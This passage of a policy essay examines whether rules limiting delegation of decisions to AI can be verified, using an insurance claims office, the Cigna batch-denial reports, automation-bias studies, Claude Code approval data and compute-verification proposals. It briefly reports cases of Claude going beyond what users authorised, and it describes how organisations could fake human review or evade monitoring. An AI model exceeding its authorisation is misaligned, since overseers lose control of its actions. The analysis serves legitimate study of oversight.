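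| California: does the office rely on it solely or primarily? | Unclear | Probably primarily, so a person must corroborate each refusal | Solely |

The insurer could keep arrangement C under the New York wording by commissioning a bias audit and giving notice. Under Article 22 it would need one of the exceptions, perhaps the customer's explicit consent. Under the Californian wording it would have to end the arrangement.

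Applying the tests to Arrangement B requires facts that an outsider lacks. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a regulator would compare the model's proposals with the final letters, all of which the insurer holds. That reasoning might not apply, though, because SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, and the CJEU relied partly on the gap in legal protection this created for applicants. An insurer that runs its own model has both the proposal and the refusal and can explain them, so a court might treat the staff member's signature as the decision. Even if the regulator finds that staff almost always accept the proposals, they may be doing so without thinking, or the proposals may usually be right.

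A summary can decide the outcome of a claim even under Arrangement A, which seems the safest. If the model omits a plumber's letter showing that the water came from a burst pipe, the staff member will refuse the claim without knowing the letter exists. Park includes this kind of condensing among the uses of AI that shape what reaches decision-makers. The Californian law might cover it, because its definition of a system's output includes "any information". However, the law also requires the system to issue a "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", and lawyers could dispute whether a one-page summary qualifies.

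### A bright line for full automation

One response to these difficulties is to stop trying to measure influence and ban only actions that no person approves. The word "solely" in Article 22 and in SB 947 comes close to such a rule. Caputo makes a related suggestion for public decisions, that governments might prohibit delegating certain matters, such as thresholds for critical risks and the use of autonomous AI in the military. He would still let AI systems help design such rules under substantial human instruction.

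Full automation is easier to check because it leaves simpler evidence. An inspector could submit a test claim and see whether the insurer's payment system accepts the model's refusal without a staff member's approval. Access permissions and logs would show the route the refusal took. The inspector wouldn't have to judge how carefully a person had read the file, because no person is involved in arrangement C. The insurer could still reconfigure the system after the visit, but the inspector would at least have something definite to look for.

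The bright line would cover C but not B, and the insurer could switch from C to B at little cost. If staff spent ten seconds approving each of the 10,000 files, the work would take about 28 hours a day, or four people's shifts. Reading each file properly for fifteen minutes would take 2,500 hours a day and more than 300 people. A company that wanted AI to decide its claims could comply with the line for roughly one-eightieth of the cost of having people decide them.

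The four people would still be useful, because each could notice a run of absurd refusals, and an investigator could question them under oath. The line between advice and decision is also more useful where a single act has enormous consequences. The launch rule would forbid a system that could fire a nuclear weapon with no human order, which is the worst case it is meant to prevent. It would still permit a commander to give that order within minutes because of a model's warning that missiles were on their way.

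Existing bans also cover only some decisions. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the version of the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors. SB 947 covers only the discipline and firing of employees, and a union contract that meets certain conditions can waive it. A Californian employer that lets software reject every applicant for a job, without anyone looking at the applications, does not violate SB 947's ban on relying solely on AI.

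## What a human signature shows about who decided

Under Article 22 and SB 947, an organisation can defend itself by producing a record that a person took part in the decision. In arrangement B of the claims office, that record would be a log with one line per file, listing the AI's proposal, the staff member's name, her final decision and the time she signed. The log is good evidence that she signed but much weaker evidence that she decided, because two offices that work in very different ways can produce the same log.

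### Two offices with the same log

Suppose two insurers each handle 10,000 claims a day with the same model. In both logs, the final decision matches the model's recommendation for 98% of claims.

In the reading office, staff read each file and decide before they see the AI's recommendation. They agree with it 98% of the time because it is usually right. In the signing office, staff sign whatever appears on the screen, except that they reverse 2% of recommendations, more or less at random, because a manager told them that a log without disagreements would look bad.

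What separates the offices is how far a decision would change if the AI's recommendation changed and the case stayed the same. This is the decision's dependence on the AI:

dependence = P(deny | AI says deny) − P(deny | AI says approve), for the same cases

The first term is the probability that staff deny a claim when the AI recommends denial, and the second is the probability that they deny it when the AI recommends approval. Dependence is near 0 in the reading office and near 1 in the signing office.

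An investigator who ignored the phrase "for the same cases" could calculate both terms from the logs. If the disagreements are spread evenly, staff in each office denied 98% of the claims the AI recommended denying and 2% of the claims it recommended approving, so the difference would be 0.96 for both offices. In the reading office, though, that difference arises because the AI and the staff found the same problems in the same files.

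To measure dependence properly, the investigator has to vary the advice. She could take 1,000 test files and toss a coin for each to decide whether staff see "deny" or "approve", so that the two groups would be alike on average. If 30% of the claims deserve denial, the reading office would deny about 30% of each group, a difference of about 0. The signing office would deny 98% of the files marked "deny" and 2% of those marked "approve". Half of the recommendations would be wrong, so an insurer could run the experiment on real claims only if someone corrected the decisions before the letters went out.

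A gentler experiment hides the AI's recommendation for some files and compares the outcomes, but it can miss staff who approve recommendations without reading the files carefully. These same staff might be competent and read a file carefully when the screen shows no recommendation. They would then reach the AI's answer about 98% of the time on their own, and the experiment would find no difference.

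Dependence measures who actually decides, which is what a limit on delegation is about. High dependence doesn't prove that the decisions are bad, since a tired claims handler who follows a good model may serve customers better than one who trusts her own judgement.

### Cigna's batch signatures

Sometimes an organisation's own records are enough to show who decided. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A physician named Nick van Terheyden had received a letter from Cigna refusing to pay for a $350 blood test, signed by one of its medical directors. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature suggested that a doctor had reviewed this one.

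According to former employees, the Cigna director who signed van Terheyden's letter probably hadn't opened his file. Cigna had a system called PXDX, which compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that the company accepted for it. PXDX flagged the mismatches, and doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

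PXDX was a lookup list, much simpler than a language model, and Cigna had used it for more than a decade. The company said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected cases without examining them, and that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Two members of Cigna health plans later sued in federal court in California, alleging, according to The Hospitalist, that Cigna had broken the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

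Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so in this case the timing is nearly enough to show who decided. But reporters got the timing from internal spreadsheets, and a patient who received the letter had only the signature. Complaints wouldn't have revealed much either, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Van Terheyden did appeal, and an outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test.

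### Experiments with judges and doctors

Most cases are less extreme than Cigna's, and the best evidence on them comes from experiments. The leading experiment was in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a 2020 analysis of the experiment, called it the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

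*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results for 1,891 cases. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in a random selection. The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 70% of the time even when the judge didn't see it. When the judge saw it, the match rate was 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0.

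Their counts also show how misleading a log can be. The table gives the share of arrested people for whom the judge required cash bail.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Ordinary court records would contain only the right-hand column, which makes the algorithm's influence look stronger than it was. That column shows a gap of about 40 points between the two kinds of recommendation. A gap of about 28 points existed even when the judge had not seen the recommendation, because the judge and the algorithm were responding to some of the same facts. Showing the recommendation added about 12 points. If it sways the judge equally in both kinds of case, dependence was about 0.12. This estimate is rough because the researchers hid some recommendations but never reversed any.

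The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge. The PSA is also a simple scoring formula, and a judge at a hearing is under much less pressure to agree with an algorithm than a claims handler with 200 files to clear. *Triage Score*, a 2026 paper on the PSA in Utah, uses a second randomised trial in which the researchers could see all the information the judges had.

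*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer and citations and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

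Chanda and colleagues found that physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. The physicians used some judgment before signing, but their resistance to the model's wrong answers depended heavily on how convincing it looked. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the model's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

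The study had no randomised comparison group, and some physicians might have improved by looking at a question twice. Every physician also had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's advice, which probably lowered their reliance on it. Doctors who see the advice first might follow it more often.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated output automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology study, found that time pressure increased reliance on the AI's advice, while more experienced professionals relied on it less. An insurer that cuts the time per file could therefore increase reliance on the AI without changing its software or written procedures.

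### Approving commands in Claude Code

Programmers who use AI assistants produce a large record of human approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

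An approval rate of 97% fits both the reading office and the signing office, because most commands are harmless and a careful programmer would approve nearly all of them too. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

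The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was announcing that an automated check would replace the permission requests for many users. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In the earlier post, however, Anthropic had reported that its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and had warned against using it in place of careful human review of critical systems.

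Claude Code users are less quick to approve Claude's plans for a piece of work, rejecting 39% of them. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and users probably have opinions about them. Measuring human control by the rejection rate would therefore give 3% or 39% for the same product, depending on whether one counted permission requests or plans.

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters and doesn't require approving every action. This seems reasonable for a programmer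 who can watch the work and undo mistakes. It would be less reassuring to an insurance customer, who may receive a refusal letter before anyone steps in.

Anthropic could study this only because Claude Code is its own product. Other companies build software on its models, and Anthropic acknowledges that a system that seems to run on its own may have human reviewers it cannot observe. The vendor of a model used in a claims office would have the same difficulty telling arrangement B from arrangement C.

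### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers should stop relying on human reviewers. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that a person keep discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

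All of these rules depend on people being able to recognise a bad recommendation, and Green argues that most of the evidence is against this. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend release, which puts more people in detention. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

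Green thinks the rules do harm if reviewers can't do what the rules expect of them. The rules make an unreliable system look safe enough to use, and when it fails, the blame falls on a junior official who had no say in buying or designing it. He criticises a 2016 Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, in which the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS but not to let it determine a sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if a score may inform only outcomes judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. The court wanted the sentence's dependence on the score to be zero, but the score can only help if the dependence is higher.

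Green proposes instead that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

A good reply to Green's first point is that review sometimes works. He himself cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, where staff caught many of the algorithm's errors. In Dane County, the judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the judge could see it, and the judge's decisions were better than the algorithm's alone. Chanda's physicians made nearly five helpful changes for every harmful one.

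Organisations can also make review more effective by having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on AI code auditors, summarises earlier research showing that people rely less on a machine when they have to do this. The reading office works this way. Organisations can also limit how much one person oversees. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to ask how many AI systems a person can oversee before fatigue causes too many errors. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that the limit is low for permission requests.

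These remedies give up much of the money that an organisation hoped to save, so competitive pressure works against them, and a rule that only requires a signature doesn't counter that pressure. Green's critique seems right about such rules, including California's requirement that a reviewer corroborate the output, if the reviewer can do so from the same data. But it doesn't show that review must fail, since his own proposal depends on some forms of review passing a test. The practical question is which tests an outsider could trust.

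### Review time, override rates and planted errors

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, because the software already records when staff open and sign a file. A very short time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, as at Cigna, although an experienced handler can decide a simple windscreen claim in seconds. Longer times are only weak evidence of reading, since staff can leave a file open while they do something else. If a regulator set a minimum of five minutes, the insurer could program the screen to disable the "sign" button until five minutes had passed.

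The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate of zero over thousands of files is suspicious unless the cases are very easy, but other rates are hard to interpret. According to Green, under some official guidance, regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if people agree with it too often. With 98% agreement, the reading office might be classed as fully automated along with the signing office. The rate also falls whenever the AI improves, even if staff work as before. It is also easy to fake. The signing office gets its 2% by reversing 200 recommendations a day at random, so some customers lose valid claims.

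Planted errors, also called seeded test cases, are much more informative because the investigator knows the right answer. Suppose a regulator inserts 50 files in which the AI's recommendation is plainly wrong. If staff in the reading office catch nine errors in ten, they will find about 45, while the signing office will reverse about one. Fifty files are half a percent of a day's work, so the test adds little work and gives a clear result. It should include wrong approvals as well as wrong denials, or an office that approved everything would pass.

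The result depends on the kind of error, though. The physicians in Chanda's study kept their right answer 92% of the time when the model's citations seemed not to support its mistake, but about a third of the time when the citations seemed to support it. A regulator who planted only crude mistakes could certify an office that misses persuasive ones. Staff may also recognise the planted files or hear that a test is coming, and read more carefully than usual until it ends.

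The larger difficulty is access. The regulator can't change what appears on a reviewer's screen without the insurer's cooperation, so the insurer would know about the test. An outsider could instead submit invented claims of a kind the model is known to get wrong, such as a burst-pipe claim that mentions groundwater in passing. If the office denied nearly all of them, that would suggest nobody was reading the files. But the regulator would first need access to the same model to find out where it fails, and the insurer can change its model whenever it likes.

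## Why training-run methods stop short of deployment

A regulator can plant errors in a claims office only if the insurer lets it in. The methods for checking training runs depend less on cooperation, because a large run is hard to hide. If regulators applied the same methods to a model in everyday use, they would learn a lot about the computing but almost nothing about who makes the decisions.

### The steps applied to a claims office

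Training verification begins with a register of chips and their locations, but an insurer that uses a commercial model may own no AI chips. It sends each file over the internet to a provider whose chips also serve thousands of other customers. The company using the chips for a training run normally also decided to start the run, so inspectors can hold it responsible for both, whereas in deployment the provider runs the chips and the insurer delegates the decisions.

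This split weakens the next step, declaring what the chips are doing. The provider could truthfully declare that it ran an approved model on its customers' requests, but it wouldn't know whether anyone at the insurer read the answers. The insurer does know, but it isn't a party to an agreement about chips.

For a cap on training, the verifier then compares the declared work with the cap. That works because a training run is one very large event. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Once a model is finished, its developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it at once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate of millions of copies by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If each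 answer took a hundred times as much computation, the chips could run only a hundredth as many copies, but deployment would still consist of a great many small events.

Delegation does not become unlawful at any particular number of these events. A hospital could have a model summarise a million scans without delegating a single diagnosis, while a public agency would break the benefits rule by sending one automatic refusal. The research ceiling does have a threshold, but it applies to the share of research that AI leads, which no meter on a chip records.

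The verifier also has less time to detect a violation. A forbidden training run takes weeks or months, so the verifier may find it before the model exists, but a deployed model can refuse a claim in seconds.

Compute accounting, which is used to find undeclared chip time, wouldn't detect if the insurer switched from arrangement B to arrangement C. The model would still process the same 10,000 files, so the provider's accounts would balance as well as before.

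Random sampling runs into trouble with numbers first. The formula from training verification, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, still gives the chance of finding something at least once in n checks, but f is now tiny. If the claims office accounts for 3 in every 100,000 of the provider's tokens, the verifier needs:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.00003) ≈ 150,000

That many samples would have a 99% chance of including the office's work at least once, and on average would include it between four and five times. Finding a hidden training run on a tenth of the chips took only 44 checks for the same chance.

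A computer could check 150,000 samples, though, and a cooperative provider could pick out the insurer's account. The bigger problem is that every sample would look lawful. To check one, the verifier reruns the same model on the same input and compares the result with the output the provider recorded. If they match, the provider ran the model it said it ran. In training verification, a mismatch exposes a false report of the computation. The insurer in arrangement C has no reason to misreport the computation, because the agreement permits it.

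The verifier could often tell arrangement A from B and C by reading the samples, because A would produce summaries, while B and C would produce proposed outcomes with reasons and draft letters. But B and C could produce identical text. The insurer's instructions to the model might say that a member of staff will check its work, but the insurer writes those instructions and can leave that line in after the staff have gone. In some versions of C, the model might operate the payment system itself through a tool call (a request from a model to another program), which the verifier could see. The insurer could avoid the tool call by having ordinary office software read the model's answer and close the claim.

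### Verifying the computation and verifying the role

"Verifying deployment" can mean two different tasks. One is verifying which model ran, on which inputs, and what it produced. The other is verifying what role the output played, including whether anyone read it, whether they could have changed it, and what the organisation then did. Limits on delegation concern the second task, but nearly all the technical work addresses the first.

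*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of claims a developer might want to prove: that it uses certain chips only for inference, that it serves a specific model that has passed certain tests, or that its training follows agreed code and data. All three concern the computation. Amodo mentions a company's internal AI research as one place where the second claim could matter. Proving it there would show which model the researchers were using, but not how much of the research the model led.

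The United Nations brief takes a broader view, listing a system's "uses at inference time" among the claims that verification could cover. That phrase could include the role an output plays in a decision. But the same list includes the amount of compute a state has, which is far easier to demonstrate, so the list makes the two claims look more alike than they are.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference. Its reasons for restricting inference are to prevent misuse and uncontrolled automated AI research, which are both particular uses of a model. A government that knows a capable model ran on certain chips can conclude that such a use was possible, but it would need to know much more to conclude that it happened.

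*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, gives the most optimistic assessment of the technical side. They judged how well states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. They think states can't yet verify rules about computations in data centres, whether for development or deployment, but probably could within a few years. One scheme would require states to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres. States would also build a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where software could check sensitive material without revealing it to either side.

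Harack and colleagues reached this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence services would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work. This makes their conclusion strong, but it is about rules that apply to computations. Under their scheme, a regulator might confirm that an approved model read a particular claim and produced a particular refusal, but it still couldn't confirm that a member of staff opened the file.

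They make an exception for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they rate verification as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years, because of technical constraints and because states guard weapons closely. The launch rule concerns command systems more than mobile devices, but states guard command systems at least as closely, so the political obstacle probably applies there too.

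Baker and colleagues claim less, covering only large-scale compute, which they define as thousands of AI chips in use for multiple months. They deliberately leave smaller activity alone because they think verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and a narrow scope is one protection against that. A provider's whole fleet of chips would fall within their scope, but an insurer running its own model for one claims office almost certainly would not. A government that extended the regime to cover the insurer would give up some of that protection.

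Baker and colleagues also limit themselves to rules about models, data and code, because once a verifier has identified which of these a developer used, it can run tests on them. In their main example, which does concern deployment, developers would have to test future frontier models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the models widely. A developer can run that test once for each model, and the result holds for every customer. The claims office has no equivalent test, since A, B and C can all use the same model and files.

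The code that differs between B and C is a few ordinary lines in the insurer's claims software, which hold each refusal until someone signs it. Those lines run on an office server, which no register of AI chips would include. Even if a regulator inspected them, it would find them present and working in the signing office.

A government might try to get around this by rewriting a delegation rule as a rule about outputs, such as a ban on models issuing refusals. Baker and colleagues caution that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule achieves its purpose. This ban probably wouldn't, because the model could write that the groundwater exclusion applies, and the insurer's software could treat that sentence as a refusal. The customer would be no better off, even though every computation complied with the rule.

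### Pauses that leave inference running

Several 2026 proposals for slowing AI would still allow inference, so that companies could keep selling their existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring developers to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until rules are in place for training to resume.

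Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a less drastic version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each developer would log every job's chip-hours, model, user and purpose, such as research, internal inference or external inference. In their example, research that improves AI capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic log wouldn't hold up against companies that want to cheat, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

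Such a log would record the insurer's files as external inference, whichever arrangement it used. If the insurer then used AI for far more of its decisions, the developer would use a larger share of its compute for customers and a smaller share for research, which would make it look more compliant under either proposal. Neither proposal aims to limit delegation, so this isn't a flaw in them, but a government that adopted one shouldn't expect it to slow delegation, and it might speed delegation up.

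Checking such a pause requires inference-only verification. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) defines this as establishing that monitored compute is used only for inference from permitted models. A verifier could rerun a sample of outputs, or the operator could supply cryptographic proofs. Either way, the verifier would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time, because an operator could serve customers for part of the day and train models for the rest.

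*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a forum post based on about a week's research, describes cruder measures to go with the reruns. Operators could slow training by unplugging the cables between racks of chips or limiting the data that passes between racks. They could also wipe the machines' memory at intervals to destroy any half-trained model hidden there. The post's author knew of no prototype that met the required standard, and considered it an open question whether governments could put inference verification in place quickly.

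Amodo is building a pilot that records the network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the results. It reports that the start-up Lucid Computing has set up a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes the failures as well as the successes. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, expects that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. He thinks the main benefit of better tools would be to let governments turn them back on.

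Lui warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to inference-only verification, though she doesn't think it is useless. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. She notes that a plan called AI 2040 recommends starting with inference-only checks and adding verified training later. The order makes little difference for delegation, because everyone in this debate assumes that customers may use the permitted models as they like.

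A second group of researchers would build the restriction into the chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen of them, from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford, proposed a "hardwired pause" that would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips suited to training and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict some of the operations that training needs. Governments would register the existing chips, check that they weren't being used for training, and gradually retire them. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause but don't trust each other.

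The proposal relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), an opinion article by members of the group, notes that a single Dutch firm, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips and depends on one German firm for their mirrors. The article accepts that training a small model on a single computer may be undetectable. But going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and a cheater would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something innocent, such as inference for paying customers.

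This would make the verifier's job much easier, because inspectors could look at what a chip is able to do instead of reconstructing what it did. Holliday says the chips could also be set to run only approved models, and the article describes chips with one approved model's parameters built into the circuits. Such a chip would establish which model ran. But an insurer could buy one and use it to refuse every claim without human review, because the chip doesn't control how the office uses the model's output. In the article's cheating scenario, the cheater falsely claims to be running inference. The insurer really would be running inference, and arrangement C would still break the rule.

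The hardwired pause would still help with the three sample rules. Holliday points out that inference-only chips would prevent the training of new models "whether it's a human doing it or the previous model doing it". That blocks much of the feedback loop that the research ceiling is meant to prevent, without anyone having to find out who led the research. A pause would also keep models from learning to do new jobs, so organisations would have less reason to hand those jobs over. It wouldn't stop them from handing over jobs that existing models already do well enough, and insurers and ministries would have ten years to find out which jobs those are.

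### Monitoring what people ask the models to do

Some researchers have considered examining how models are used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with a ban on certain kinds of AI research, where chip checks have the same gap: they would stop forbidden training but allow inference on existing models, and a capable model could do the forbidden research during inference. To address this, the paper describes running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over all inference, including users' requests and the models' tool calls and outputs.

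Screening inference requests with a classifier would be extremely intrusive and would work only on monitored chips. Inference needs relatively few chips, so the verifier would be confident only if monitoring covered virtually every relevant cluster. Delegation is also harder to detect than a request about training methods. A classifier can identify such a request because the forbidden subject is in the text, but a groundwater refusal reads the same whether it is about to reach a staff member or a customer.

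AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a much simpler approach called Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies and could read their internal messages, work logs, code and the data on their chips. It argues that governments could do this now, without waiting for better technology. Inspectors could learn something about who decides by reading what staff wrote when they disagreed with a model and seeing whether anything changed. Frontier AI companies are few, and their governments might agree that they are dangerous enough to justify such inspections, but it's hard to imagine anyone placing resident inspectors in thousands of insurers, or any government admitting a rival's inspectors to its nuclear command.

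### Models on private machines

Everything so far assumes that the model runs on monitored chips. An organisation can avoid monitoring by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips but not of open-weight models. China therefore can't easily buy the newest training chips but can use and build on models that American companies trained with them.

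If a company buys enough chips to train a frontier model, sellers and tax authorities will have records of the purchases. But an insurer can use an open-weight model by downloading a file and running it on its own machines, so there is no provider to keep a log or hand over a sample. The computing could be far below the scale that Baker and colleagues want to oversee. A pause on training wouldn't remove copies already downloaded, and retiring old training chips from large data centres might not affect an office server.

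Stricter monitoring of providers could even push dishonest customers towards private machines. An insurer that wanted to run arrangement C while claiming to run B would have a reason to switch, and it could do so with a model that had been public for years. Honest insurers might stay with a commercial service because it is convenient and often better.

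## What token counts reveal about an organisation

An insurer that uses a commercial model over the internet leaves a record, because its provider normally charges by the token and has to count them. According to a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026), a growing number of companies sell access to models this way. For each call (one request and the model's answer), a typical meter records the customer's account, the model, the time, and the number of input tokens the model read and output tokens it wrote. Policy writers call this inference metering, and the provider can do it without keeping any of the text.

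Who holds the token record depends on how the insurer gets the model. The developer holds it if the insurer deals with the developer directly, and the cloud company holds it if the insurer rents the model through one. If the insurer buys claims software from a firm that calls a model in the background, the model provider may see only the software firm's account, which combines many insurers' files. If the insurer runs its own copy of an open-weight model, nobody outside the insurer counts the tokens. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) quotes a senior Chinese industry official as saying that Chinese open-source models have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. Many of those are presumably repeat downloads.

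Governments can also collect token totals. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports a national figure based on monitoring by China's National Data Administration.

### The claims office on the meter

Suppose each file takes 3,000 tokens. The model reads 2,400 of them, or about 1,800 words of claim form, policy and letters, and writes the other 600, which is about a page. The day's total is:

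10,000 files × 3,000 tokens = 30 million tokens

The page is a summary in arrangement A and a proposed outcome with a draft letter in B and C. Metered usage is 24 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens in all three arrangements.

The claims office would also be a small customer by token use. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies' earnings, notes that Microsoft had over 250 customers on course to use more than 1 trillion tokens each in a year. The office would use about 11 billion, roughly a ninetieth of 1 trillion, while settling 3.65 million claims.

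### Deciding more with fewer tokens

The insurer could also delegate more while using fewer tokens. It could tell the model to answer "deny" or "pay", which may take a single token, and let ordinary software fill in a standard letter. The total would fall to about 24 million tokens a day. If the insurer also replaced each file with a 300-token form, the total would be about 3 million, a tenth of the original, and the model would still decide every claim.

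By contrast, suppose staff decide each claim themselves but first ask the model ten questions about the file. The model normally rereads the whole file for each question, so ten questions use at least 24,000 tokens. The office would use 240 million tokens a day, eight times as many as in arrangement C, even though people would make every decision.

Something like the one-word case already exists. The Chinese report described by Global Times mentions an AI agent in Liaoning province that helps a public hotline route requests. Naming a department takes very few tokens, but the choice may determine whether a caller gets help.

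In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Conversations in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Claude wrote more per turn, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns, so part of the extra volume came from people being more involved. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though a short answer about a medicine could easily matter more than a long table.

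The same report has the best evidence that token volume and delegation are correlated. A classifier scored how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Across types of output, such as apps, translations and recipes, the average score rose with typical token use, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.68. But the score measures how many choices the task left open. Building a website scores high because the model has to choose a design, although the customer can look at the result and reject it. Refusing somebody's claim under a fixed policy leaves the model little room to choose, but the refusal could still settle the claim.

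### Growth

A regulator might look for rapid growth in token use, since organisations usually use more tokens as they hand more work to AI. Google's *Q3 earnings call* gave the company's total as over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in autumn 2025 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), up from the 980 trillion announced in July. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a later figure of over 3.2 quadrillion. China's use rose from about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), and was above 500 trillion by June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

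The Chinese figures are hard to reconcile. The industry report covered by Global Times puts June's total at nearly four times that of December 2025, so December's would have been about 130 trillion and almost all of the growth would have come after March. Yet Xinhua still gave 140 trillion as the current figure in August. The agencies may be counting different things.

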